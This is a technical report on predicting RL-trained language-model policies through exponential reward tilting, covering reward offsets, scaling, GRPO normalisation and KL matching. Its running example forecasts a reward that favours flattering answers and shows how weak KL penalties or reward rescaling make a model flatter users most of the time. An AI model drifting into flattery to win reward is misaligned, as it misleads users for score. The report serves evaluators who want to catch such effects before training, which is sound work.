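# How reward scale and scoring noise affect policies predicted by exponential reward tilting

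## From scored candidates to a predicted policy

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the stage of training in which a language model produces outputs, receives a numerical score for each, and shifts its probabilities towards outputs that score well. Developers usually add a penalty that discourages the model from moving far from where it started. Exponential tilting gives the ideal end point of this training. It divides each possible output's score by the weight of the penalty, takes the exponential of the result, multiplies that by the starting model's probability for the output, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. This requires only the starting model and the scores, so an evaluator can sample some outputs, score them, and compute which behaviours training would favour without training the model.

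The main reason to predict a policy before training it is that RL takes a lot of compute. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimate that a single run takes hundreds of GPU-hours. They observe that teams learn whether a reward edit worked only after training, so they evaluate most edits on short runs or not at all. In *PoEM*, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) add that RL is sometimes unstable and that developers must repeat it every time the reward changes. Both papers start from the tilting formula, but Wang and colleagues use a first-order version of it, while Hamidieh and colleagues combine models already trained with RL on other rewards. The simplest use is to apply the formula directly to scored samples. An evaluator can then check whether a new reward encourages flattery, for example, before anyone trains on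 it.

### The objective

In RL, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. For a language model, the action is a whole response y to a prompt x, so the policy π(y|x) is the model's probability distribution over responses. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before RL, which developers have usually fine-tuned on examples of good responses.

The reward r(x, y) is the score. It can come from a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs unit tests on code. For qualities that no program can check, developers train a reward model, a second network that predicts human preferences. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method. Labellers see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))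 is the logistic function. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. The difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt is their margin. In this model, a margin of 1 corresponds to a preference rate of 73%, and a margin of 0.1 to a rate of 52.5%.

The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

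KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The divergence is the average, over responses drawn from π, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under π to its probability under π_ref. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. If π always gives one response that π_ref gives 5% of the time, the divergence is log 20, or about 3.0. If π can produce a response that π_ref never produces, the divergence is infinite.

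RL with a KL penalty looks for the policy that maximises

J(π) = E_π[r] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

where E_π[r] is the average reward of responses drawn from π, and β, the KL coefficient, is the weight of the penalty. It works as an exchange rate between reward and divergence. At β = 0.1, a policy must gain 0.1 in average reward to pay for each additional unit of KL. A small β means a weak penalty.

Without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Rafailov and colleagues give another reason for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text resembling its training data, and the penalty keeps the policy near that text.

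### The optimum

The best policy under this objective follows from a short piece of algebra. Fix one prompt and leave x out of the notation. Define a candidate for the optimum,

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

where Z only makes the probabilities add up to one. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(y) = β · log[π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β · log Z

Now put this expression in place of r in the objective. The average reward becomes β · E_π[log(π*/π_ref)] + β · log Z, and the penalty subtracts β · E_π[log(π/π_ref)]. The π_ref terms cancel, which leaves

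J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*. So the tilted policy π* is the unique optimum, and the maximum value of the objective is β · log Z. The proof needs no calculus. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives the same result and several classical ones using only the fact that KL divergence cannot be negative.

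The rewritten objective also shows that any other policy π falls short of the maximum by exactly β · KL(π‖π*), averaged over prompts, as Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*. When β is small, this shortfall can be small even for a policy some distance from the optimum.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the strength of the evidence that a response is good, and the tilted policy is the posterior. On this reading, RL reweights responses the model could already produce. A response with zero probability under π_ref keeps zero probability under π*, however high its reward.

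The derivation allows π to be any distribution. A real network has limited capacity and is trained for a limited number of steps, so the trained policy may not reach π*.

For comparing two responses there is a more convenient version. Divide π*(y₁) by π*(y₂), and Z drops out. In logarithms,

log[π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = log[π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β

The log-odds after training equal the log-odds before training plus the margin divided by β. A margin of 0.1 therefore multiplies the odds by e (about 2.7) when β = 0.1, and by e⁵ (about 148) when β = 0.02. The calculation uses only the two responses being compared, so an evaluator who cares about only those two can ignore the rest.

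### A running example

Suppose a user asks a model to comment on a business plan, and the reference policy responds with one of three strategies, where a strategy is a class of outputs that share a behaviour. Strategy A is a direct answer, which the reference policy gives 60% of the time and which earns a reward of 0.50. Strategy B is a long answer with headings and lists, which it gives 35% of the time and which earns 0.60. Strategy C is an answer that flatters the user, which it gives only 5% of the time but which earns the highest reward, 0.65. For now, every output within a strategy has the same reward.

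Under that simplification the formula applies to whole strategies as it does to single outputs. Take β = 0.1. Dividing the rewards by β gives 5, 6 and 6.5, whose exponentials are 148.4, 403.4 and 665.1. Multiply each by its reference share:

- A: 0.60 × 148.4 = 89.0
- B: 0.35 × 403.4 = 141.2
- C: 0.05 × 665.1 = 33.3

The total, Z, is 263.5. Dividing each weight by Z gives predicted shares of 0.338, 0.536 and 0.126. The same calculation at other values of β gives the rest of the table.

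| KL coefficient β | A: direct | B: long, formatted | C: flattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.600 | 0.350 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.574 | 0.370 | 0.056 |
| 0.1 | 0.338 | 0.536 | 0.126 |
| 0.05 | 0.143 | 0.617 | 0.240 |
| 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.363 | 0.632 |

At β = 1, training would hardly change the model. At β = 0.02, the direct answer would almost disappear, and flattery would grow from one response in twenty to nearly two thirds of responses. Strategy B gains at A's expense while the penalty is moderately strong, then loses to C once the penalty is weak enough for C's extra 0.05 of reward to outweigh its initial rarity.

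The odds form gives the values of β at which the order changes. A starts out 0.60/0.35 times as likely as B, so the two are equally likely when 0.10/β = log(0.60/0.35), or β ≈ 0.19. A starts out twelve times as likely as C, and those two are equally likely at β ≈ 0.060. B starts out seven times as likely as C, but C's reward margin over B is only 0.05, so C doesn't match B until β falls to about 0.026. Values this low are used in practice. Wang and colleagues ran their experiments at β = 0.005 on standardised rewards.

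At β = 0.1, the tilted policy achieves a higher objective than either leaving the model unchanged or always flattering. The unchanged model has an average reward of 0.5425 and no penalty, so its objective is 0.5425. A model that always flatters has a reward of 0.65 and a penalty of 0.1 × log 20, about 0.30, so its objective is 0.350. The tilted policy has an average reward of 0.5725 and a divergence of 0.151 from the reference policy, so its objective is 0.557, which equals β · log Z, as derived. This is only 0.015 higher than without training, although the share of flattering answers has more than doubled.

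### From the formula to a candidate pool

Nobody can sum over every possible response, so Z is out of reach for a real model, and so are the exact shares. What an evaluator can do is draw a finite set of responses y₁, …, y_n from the reference policy for one prompt and score each of them. This set is the candidate pool. Candidate i then receives the weight

w_i = exp(r_i/β) / Σ_j exp(r_j/β)

and the predicted share of a strategy is the sum of the weights of the candidates that belong to it. The evaluator needs some way to sort candidates into strategies, such as a classifier or a human reader, but does not need the model's probabilities for anything.

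This expression has no π_ref term because the reference probabilities are already reflected in how often each kind of response appears in the pool. Suppose the pool for the running example holds 100 candidates and matches the reference shares exactly: 60 direct answers, 35 formatted ones and 5 flattering ones. At β = 0.1, each direct answer has a weight of 0.0056, each formatted answer 0.0153 and each flattering answer 0.0252. Summing the weights within each strategy gives 0.338, 0.536 and 0.126, the same row as in the table.

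Shu and colleagues prove in general that the weight that converts samples from π_ref into samples from π* is the ratio π*/π_ref, and that this weight is unique up to a constant factor for each prompt. The reference probability cancels in the ratio, leaving exp(r/β)/Z. The average of exp(r_i/β) over the candidates in the pool estimates Z, and *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that this estimate is unbiased. Replacing Z with this average, and dividing by n because each candidate represents 1/n of the pool, gives w_i.

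Multiplying by π_ref again would therefore count it twice. If each strategy in the example consisted of one possible text, the mistake would change the shares at β = 0.1 to 0.511, 0.473 and 0.016. The predicted share for flattery would be too low by a factor of eight, and we would wrongly conclude that training makes flattery rarer when it makes it more common. The error is worse with real text, because the probability of a complete response shrinks with every additional word, so the shortest candidates would get most of the weight. The faulty weights describe the optimum for a different reward, r + β · log π_ref, which also favours outputs that are already likely under the starting model. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) studies the case where the reward is only the model's own log-probability. The optimum is then π_ref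 raised to the power 1 + 1/β and renormalised, which is a sharpened copy of the starting model.

π_ref belongs in the weights only when the candidates come from some other distribution q, such as a different model or the same model at a lower sampling temperature. The candidates' frequencies then reflect q, so each weight needs the correction factor π_ref(y_i)/q(y_i) before normalisation. Sampling from the unmodified reference policy makes this correction unnecessary.

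The same weights can also be used to generate text. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes a method that draws n responses from the reference model and returns one at random, with probabilities w_i. The paper proves that the distribution of the returned response approaches the tilted policy as n grows, with a KL divergence that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. This supports using the pool for prediction, although the pool can be too small, especially when β is small.

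An evaluator normally wants a forecast for many prompts. Each prompt has its own π_ref and its own Z, so the evaluator must normalise the weights within each prompt before averaging the shares across prompts. Pooling all the candidates would give most of the weight to the prompts with high rewards, even if no strategy had an advantage on any of them.

### Origins and notation

The formula is much older than language models. In statistical physics, the Boltzmann distribution gives each state of a system a probability proportional to exp(−energy/temperature). The tilted policy has the same form, with reward as negative energy, β as temperature, and π_ref as the starting distribution. Tilting a distribution by an exponential factor is usually named after the actuary Fredrik Esscher, and insurance mathematics still uses the Esscher transform. According to Dymetman, Kappen in 2005 and Todorov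 in 2007 independently found the result in control theory for problems with a KL cost, and the approach became known as "KL control". He says that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. Korbak and colleagues gave the Bayesian interpretation in 2022. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues inverted the formula to express the reward through the optimal policy, which let them train a model directly on preference data without a separate reward model.

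Because of this scattered history, papers define β inconsistently. Korbak, Rafailov, Shu, Hamidieh and their colleagues all use it for the weight of the penalty, as this report does, but other papers use it for the inverse. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) weights candidates by exp(β · r) and calls β a temperature, even though a larger β makes the choice sharper. *Multiple Importance Sampling for Guided Speculative Inference* (2026) divides the KL term by β in the objective. A β of 0.05 in this report corresponds to 20 in those two papers. In the running example, putting 0.05 into exp(β · r) by mistake would give predicted shares of 0.599, 0.351 and 0.050, which are practically the same as the reference policy's. The correct prediction is 0.143, 0.617 and 0.240. If a paper's policy returns to π_ref as β grows very large, β is the penalty weight. If the policy settles on the highest-scoring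 response, β is the inverse.

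## Offsets, scale and the effective temperature

A judge model may grade answers from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100, and a reward model's outputs have no natural zero. Adding the same amount to every candidate's score for a prompt does not change the tilting formula's prediction, but multiplying the scores by a constant has the same effect as changing β.

### Offsets that cancel

Let b(x) be any quantity that depends on the prompt but not on the response, and replace the reward r(x, y) with r(x, y) + b(x). The unnormalised weight of each response becomes

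π_ref(y|x) · exp((r(x, y) + b(x))/β) = exp(b(x)/β) · π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The factor exp(b(x)/β) is the same for every response to the prompt. The normaliser Z is the sum of the responses' weights, so it is multiplied by the same factor, which cancels when each weight is divided by Z. Adding b(x) to the reward also adds b(x) to the objective J for every policy, so the same policy remains optimal.

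In the running example, the average reward under the reference policy is 0.5425. Subtracting it leaves rewards of −0.0425, 0.0575 and 0.1075. At β = 0.1, this changes the weights from 89.0, 141.2 and 33.3 to 0.392, 0.622 and 0.147. Dividing each weight by the total still gives shares of 0.338, 0.536 and 0.126.

So it doesn't matter if a judge grades every answer to a hard question equally harshly, or that a reward model trained on comparisons has an arbitrary zero. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the differences between rewards, so an offset shared by all responses to a prompt cannot be inferred from the labellers' choices. Subtracting the highest score in the candidate pool before taking exponentials prevents numerical overflow and leaves the normalised weights unchanged. In double-precision arithmetic, an exponential overflows once its exponent passes about 709, and a raw score of 40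 at β = 0.05 gives an exponent of 800.

### Offsets that change the prediction

An offset that differs between responses to the same prompt does not cancel. Suppose a developer adds 0.05 to the reward for flattering answers. At β = 0.1, this bonus multiplies their odds relative to every other strategy by e^0.5, about 1.65, and raises their predicted share from 0.126 to 0.192. At β = 0.02, it multiplies the odds by e^2.5, about 12, and raises the predicted share from 0.632 to 0.954.

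A term that grows with length works the same way, although it can look like a neutral constant because its coefficient is the same for every response. Suppose the reward includes 0.0001 per token (a word or part of a word). If direct answers are 150 tokens long, formatted ones 600 and flattering ones 200, formatted answers gain 0.045 more reward than direct ones. At β = 0.1, the predicted shares become 0.258, 0.641 and 0.101. A coefficient of λ per token changes the log-odds between two responses by λ/β times their difference in length. The term cancels only if all the candidates are equally long.

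Clipping can also make a harmless offset harmful. Many training pipelines cap rewards to limit the influence of outliers. A cap at 1 has no effect on rewards of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.65. Adding 0.40 first raises them to 0.90, 1.00 and 1.05, and the cap then cuts the last to 1.00. Flattery no longer scores higher than the formatted answer, and at β = 0.02 its predicted share falls from 0.632 to 0.124. An evaluator who clips scores therefore needs to apply the shift and the cap in the same order as the training run.

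### Scale as inverse temperature

Now multiply every reward by a positive constant c. The exponent in the tilting formula becomes

c · r(x, y)/β = r(x, y)/(β/c)

which is the exponent for the original reward with β/c in place of β. The objective shows the same equivalence, because c · E_π[r] − β · KL = c · (E_π[r] − (β/c) · KL), and the factor c in front does not change which policy is best. The ratio β/c is the effective temperature. It alone fixes how sharply the tilted policy favours high scores.

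Doubling the rewards in the running example gives 1.0, 1.2 and 1.3. At β = 0.1 the exponents are then 10, 12 and 13, and the shares are 0.143, 0.617 and 0.240, the same as in the β = 0.05 row of the earlier table.

A value of β therefore means little without the units of the reward. If a judge grades the same three strategies at 50, 60 and 65 out of 100, β = 0.1 gives an effective temperature of 0.001 on the 0-to-1 scale, and the formula predicts that the policy will flatter almost every time. Multiplying every margin by a factor below one, to allow for noise in the scores, is likewise equivalent to raising the temperature.

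### The effective temperature of a planned run

To find the temperature, an evaluator needs β from the training configuration and the factor c that converts the evaluator's scores to the training reward. The evaluator can either transform the scores exactly as the training run will and tilt with β, or leave the scores alone and tilt with β/c. These are equivalent, but transforming the scores and then tilting with β/c applies the scaling twice.

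If the run optimises the raw scores, c is 1 and the effective temperature is β. Many runs subtract the average reward of each prompt's samples, which is an offset and should cancel. However, Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that including the sample being scored in the average multiplies the reward term by 1 − 1/G, where G is the number of samples per prompt. With eight samples, a β of 0.04 gives an effective temperature of 0.046. With 64 samples, the correction is under 2%.

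Developers often standardise rewards with fixed constants, replacing r with (r − m)/s, where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the reward over a large set of responses. Subtracting m leaves the tilted policy unchanged, but dividing by s scales the reward by c = 1/s, so the effective temperature in raw units is β · s. For example, Hamidieh and colleagues standardised each of their 20 programmatic rewards using 36,000 responses.

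The effective temperature depends on which responses are used to compute s. Differences between easy and hard prompts inflate a standard deviation taken over a whole dataset, although they cancel in the tilting formula. Suppose s = 0.2 across the dataset because average rewards vary widely between prompts, while rewards for the business-plan prompt have a standard deviation of only 0.053. With β = 0.04, the effective temperature is 0.04 × 0.2 = 0.008. The recipe in *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (2026) avoids this inflation by dividing by a running average of the standard deviations within questions. Every question still has the same temperature at a given moment, but that temperature changes with the running average.

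### A separate temperature for every prompt

Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in their 2024 paper on the DeepSeekMath model, uses a different rule. For each prompt it samples a group of G responses from the current policy and gives response i the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

The advantage determines how strongly the training step raises or lowers the probability of a response. Subtracting the mean is harmless, but dividing by the standard deviation gives each prompt its own scale factor. Vojnovic and Yun show that, for large groups, the division amounts to replacing β with β · s(x), where s(x) is the standard deviation of the reward across responses to prompt x.

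In the running example, the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.053 under the reference policy. The table compares three ways of preparing these rewards at β = 0.04, with s(x) held at its starting value.

| Training reward | Effective temperature | A: direct | B: long, formatted | C: flattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.04 | 0.086 | 0.610 | 0.304 |
| Divided by the dataset's standard deviation (0.2) | 0.008 | 0.000 | 0.013 | 0.987 |
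| Divided by the prompt's standard deviation (0.053) | 0.0021 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

An evaluator who tilted the raw scores with the β from the configuration file would predict flattery in 30% of responses, but the optimal policy for the reward GRPO actually uses would produce it in nearly all of them.

A second prompt has the same reference shares but rewards of 0.500, 0.510 and 0.515, so its margins are a tenth as large. With raw rewards at β = 0.1, training would barely change the policy on this prompt, giving shares of 0.574, 0.370 and 0.056. But the standard deviation is also a tenth as large, so after the division the two prompts have identical rewards. At β = 1.88, which corresponds to 0.1 in raw units for the original prompt, both end up with shares of 0.338, 0.536 and 0.126, so a margin of 0.015 on the second prompt has as much influence as a margin of 0.15 on the first.

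*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives a similar example with groups of three. Rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 reflect real differences in quality, while rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 are close to a tie, yet dividing by the standard deviation gives both groups advantages of about −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Groups of two are the extreme case because the higher score always receives +1 and the lower −1, as Vojnovic and Yun point out, regardless of the size of the margin.

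Pass/fail rewards have the same problem in a milder form. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the reward's standard deviation is √(p(1−p)), which is 0.5 for a problem it solves half the time and 0.22 for one it solves 5% of the time. With raw rewards at β = 0.5, tilting raises the success rate from 50% to 88% on the first problem and from 5% to 28% on the second. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation and doubling β to 1 leaves the first result at 88% but raises the second to 84%. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) derives that, for weak tilting with raw rewards, the divergence between the initial and the optimal policy is about p(1−p)/(2β²), which is largest for problems the initial policy solves half the time. Standardising the rewards changes this to about 1/(2β²), whatever the difficulty.

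*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes the same effect through the objective. With pass/fail rewards and large groups, GRPO maximises 2 · arcsin√p rather than the success rate p, so a small improvement on a problem with a success rate of 5% or 95% counts about 4.6 times as much as it would if GRPO maximised p. Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, gives an improvement of a given size the same weight at every success rate.

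#### Why GRPO's optimum is not exactly the tilted policy

The calculations above hold s(x) fixed, but GRPO recomputes it from the current policy at each step. As the policy concentrates on one strategy, the spread of its rewards shrinks and the effective temperature falls. In the running example, the standard deviation drops from 0.053 to 0.025 by the time flattery makes up 63% of responses. The penalty then has about half its original weight relative to the reward, which pushes the policy further in the same direction.

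GRPO's penalty also differs from the one in the tilting formula. Vojnovic and Yun find that, at a policy where training comes to rest, it behaves like the reverse divergence KL(π_ref‖π). The resting policy then multiplies each reference probability by 1/(1 − u), where u is the response's average advantage divided by β, and not by an exponential. For a question with two possible answers and large groups, they derive a formula in which the final probability of the better answer depends on β and its reference probability, but not on how much higher its reward is. At β = 1, an answer that starts at 5% ends at 55% by their formula, against 84% by tilting with a fixed s(x). At β = 0.04 the difference matters little in practice, because the better answer ends above 99.8% by their formula from any non-zero start. Exact tilting returns if the developer removes the division by s(x) and corrects the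 penalty to measure KL(π‖π_ref).

The effect of normalising the reward also depends on where the code applies the KL penalty. Some recipes add the penalty to the loss after normalising, so the division rescales only the reward and changes its weight relative to the penalty. Others subtract the penalty from the reward before normalising, so the division rescales both, and within a single prompt the penalty's weight relative to the raw reward stays at roughly β. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that the two arrangements optimise different objectives. An evaluator therefore needs to check where a recipe applies the penalty as well as its coefficient.

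#### Consequences in training

The division is most likely to cause trouble in nearly tied groups, because scoring noise can make up most of the difference between their members. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) writes each reward as a true value plus noise and points out that the division gives every prompt's rewards unit variance, however much of that variance is noise. In an experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a learned reward model, removing the division raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, from 48.7% to 52.6%, and the score on a creative-writing benchmark from 61.1% to 68.1%. Removing it made little difference on mathematics problems with exact pass/fail rewards.

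Fractional rewards can make the enlargement extreme. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trains a recommender whose reward is the share of people who named a given item. In a group of eight where only one response scores above zero, that response has an advantage of 2.65, whether one person in 40 named its item or all 40 did. One run on a 3-billion-parameter model diverged, with its KL rising from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. A similar run on another model, with an added control on length, trained normally, so the paper treats the 40-fold enlargement as a worst case. With pass/fail rewards, the enlargement can't get this large in groups of eight, because the standard deviation of any mixed group is between 0.33 and 0.5.

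Dividing by the standard deviation can also cancel a coefficient that a developer chose deliberately. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer, minus a tiny penalty for length. In a group where every answer is wrong, only the length penalty varies, and the division rescales it to a standard deviation of 1, however small its coefficient. *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026) describes earlier work that formalised this cancellation and found that it could cause training to collapse. A forecast that treated the length term as negligible would be wrong on the hardest prompts.

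Other experiments find no such effects. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model trained for 80 steps reached an accuracy of 0.526 with the division. Without it, and with a different length normalisation, accuracy was 0.529 or 0.544, depending on the random seed. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* also found a difference no larger than the variation between seeds. These experiments compare short runs, but the tilting formula describes the policy at the end of training. Every variant was still changing at 80 steps, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have reached the same final policy.

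The end point of training under group normalisation can sometimes still be predicted, but only with a calculation that includes the normalisation. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studies a bonus for diverse answers. With this bonus, the division step in the normalisation moves the end point by up to 0.19. No closed formula exists for the end point, but policies trained from a 9-billion-parameter model ended within 0.01 of the numerical prediction.

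### What current recipes use

Published recipes differ greatly in both scaling and β. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documents a widely used implementation in the company's TRL library. By default, the implementation divides by each group's standard deviation and sets β to 0, which removes the KL term. Vojnovic and Yun gave the default β as 0.04 in early 2025. The documentation now describes omitting the KL penalty as common practice, and *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) also reports that many implementations omit it. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* includes an example in the style of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with β = 0.001. It also includes a recipe called Lite PPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch and has no penalty.

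Research papers vary in the same way. *TIER* (2026), which trains models to combine software tools, uses group normalisation with β = 0.04. *Sample What You Say* (2026) subtracts the group mean but does not divide, because the size of the advantage in its method measures how far the model is from its target, and division would remove that information. Hamidieh and colleagues used different settings for different sets of models.

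| Recipe | Division of the reward | β | Effective temperature in raw units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, GRPO default | Each prompt's standard deviation | 0 | None |
| Hugging Face, DeepSeek-R1 style | Each prompt's standard deviation | 0.001 | 0.001 · s(x) |
| Hugging Face, Lite PPO | The batch's standard deviation | 0 | None |
| *TIER* | Each prompt's standard deviation | 0.04 | 0.04 · s(x) |
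| *Sample What You Say* | None | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* | One running standard deviation | No KL term | None |
| Hamidieh and colleagues, programmatic rewards with GRPO | Each prompt's standard deviation | 0.04 | 0.04 · s(x) |
| Hamidieh and colleagues, mathematics and tool use | None | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The entries with s(x) are approximate, for the reasons given above, and very low. With a pass/fail reward and a 50% success rate, the DeepSeek-R1-style example has an effective temperature of 0.0005. This multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^2000, so the formula predicts only correct answers to any problem that the reference policy can solve at all.

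*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) offers indirect evidence that the division weakens the penalty. Its experiments used very small models and a strong penalty of β = 1, and measured how many successful groups a run needed. Runs with both the penalty and the division needed about as many as runs with neither. We would expect this result if the division lowers the effective coefficient, but it doesn't measure the temperature directly.

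When β is 0, the formula gives no finite temperature, and in the running example its limit as β approaches 0 is a policy that always flatters. A real run stops before reaching that policy, at a point that depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and any cap on update size. Multiplying the rewards by a constant then changes the size of the steps towards the optimum but no longer changes the optimum itself. Even with a KL term, a run can stop so early that its measured coefficient differs from the configured one.

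### Matching a KL budget

An evaluator who doesn't know the temperature can instead choose the β at which the tilted policy has the expected KL divergence from the reference policy. Developers often have a rough idea of this divergence from earlier runs with the same settings, and some algorithms adjust the KL coefficient during training to reach a target KL.

This works because the divergence moves in only one direction as β changes. Write t = 1/β. The logarithm of the tilted policy's probability ratio is t · r − log Z, so

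KL(π*‖π_ref) = t · E*[r] − log Z

where E* is the average under π*. Differentiate with respect to t. The derivative of log Z is E*[r], and the derivative of E*[r] is Var*[r], the variance of the reward under π*. This gives

d KL/dt = E*[r] + t · Var*[r] − E*[r] = Var*[r]/β

A variance is never negative, so the KL never falls as 1/β rises. If the candidates have different scores, the KL strictly increases, and each achievable KL corresponds to exactly one β. In *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching*, Dong, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove this result for policies that control simulated robots, though their β is the inverse of the one here. Their algorithm adjusts the weight of a KL penalty throughout training to keep the KL within a set limit. When trained only on recorded data, it succeeded on 68% of attempts across 50 benchmark tasks, compared with 46% for the best alternative they tested.

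For a candidate pool of n responses with weights w_i, the divergence is Σ_i w_i · log(n · w_i). The evaluator computes it at a trial β, lowers β if the divergence is too small or raises β if it is too large, and repeats. The values for the running example are as follows.

| β | KL(π*‖π_ref) | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.056 |
| 0.1 | 0.151 | 0.126 |
| 0.05 | 0.520 | 0.240 |
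| 0.031 | 0.995 | 0.402 |
| 0.02 | 1.598 | 0.632 |
| 0.01 | 2.724 | 0.955 |
| Towards 0 | 2.996 | 1.000 |

If earlier runs ended with a KL of about 1, the matching β is 0.031, and the predicted shares are 0.038, 0.560 and 0.402. If the scores had been out of 100, the same search would have found β = 3.1 and the same shares, so the prediction no longer depends on the units of the reward. It does still depend on the KL, and an expected KL range of 0.5 to 1.6 gives predicted flattery in roughly 24% to 63% of responses.

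The match requires the KL of whole responses, but training software commonly reports an average per token. At 0.01 per token, a 300-token response has a KL of about 3. Hugging Face's GRPO trainer records the KL only when β is not zero, so someone using the default settings has to compute it separately. A pool of 100 candidates also cannot represent a run whose KL exceeds log 100, or about 4.6, and this limit is lower if several candidates tie for the highest score.

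A single KL figure can also determine only one parameter. If the run uses raw rewards or a common scale, the evaluator should use one β for all prompts and match the average KL across them. If the run divides rewards by each prompt's standard deviation, the evaluator should set the temperature for prompt x to k · s(x) and search for the k that gives the right average. The two procedures can agree on the average KL and still predict different behaviour on particular prompts. Part of a trained model's divergence may also come from changes in wording or length that barely raise the score, in which case matching the total KL overstates how far the model moves towards high scores.

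### PoEM: predictions from policies already trained

PoEM (Product of Experts Mixing), which Hamidieh and colleagues at MIT released in September 2026, tests these ideas about offset and scale on trained models. It predicts the result of training on a new reward by combining policies that RL has already produced from the same reference model. For each of these trained policies, or experts, it uses the log-ratio

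φ_k(x, y) = log π_k(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)

If π_k is the exact optimum for reward r_k, then its log-ratio φ_k = log(π_k/π_ref) equals r_k/β plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. So if a new reward is a weighted sum of the old ones with weights α_k, its tilted policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(Σ_k α_k φ_k). To find the weights for a new reward, PoEM scores several sample responses to each of a few hundred prompts and regresses the scores on the experts' log-ratios. It then generates text by adding the weighted log-ratios to the reference model's log-probabilities at each token.

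Before the regression, PoEM subtracts each prompt's average from the scores and the log-ratios. These averages have no effect in the tilting formula, but differences between prompts would distort the regression weights. On the experts trained with GRPO, four centred responses for each of 100 prompts gave weights with a cosine similarity of 0.94 to those from the full data (1 means the same direction). With one response for each of 320 prompts, centring is impossible, and the similarity fell to 0.38.

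PoEM can also multiply the combined log-ratios by a strength factor γ, which for complete responses is equivalent to replacing β with β/γ. In theory γ should be 1, but Hamidieh and colleagues found this too weak for experts trained with GRPO or with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), Rafailov and colleagues' method for training directly on preference pairs. Both methods discard the scale of the reward. GRPO divides it out, and DPO uses only which response in each pair was preferred. A policy trained on a combined reward therefore moved about as far from the reference model as each expert had, however small the spread of the combined reward.

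For example, suppose four uncorrelated rewards each have a standard deviation of 1 within a prompt. Their average has a standard deviation of 0.5, so GRPO doubles the average when it divides by the standard deviation. Averaging the experts' log-ratios leaves out this doubling, so the correct γ is 2. The paper estimates γ from the correlations between the experts' log-ratios. In three of its test cases, with two, four and eight rewards, the estimates were 1.29, 1.63 and 2.00 respectively. Experts trained on reward models with PPO, an older RL algorithm, needed no such correction because their training put the KL penalty in the reward and kept the reward's scale.

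The main tests used models with 0.6 billion parameters and compared each prediction with a policy trained with RL on the new reward. The reward error in the table is 0 if PoEM matches the reward gain from RL and 1 if it is as far off as the untrained model. The relative KL is the distance from the trained policy to the prediction, divided by the distance from the trained policy to the reference model.

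| Experts | Combined rewards tested | Median reward error, fitted weights | Median reward error, true weights | Median relative KL, true weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 programmatic rewards, GRPO | 32 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| The same rewards, DPO | 32 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 1.05 |
| 4 reward models, PPO | 8 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness, PPO | 3 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.58 |

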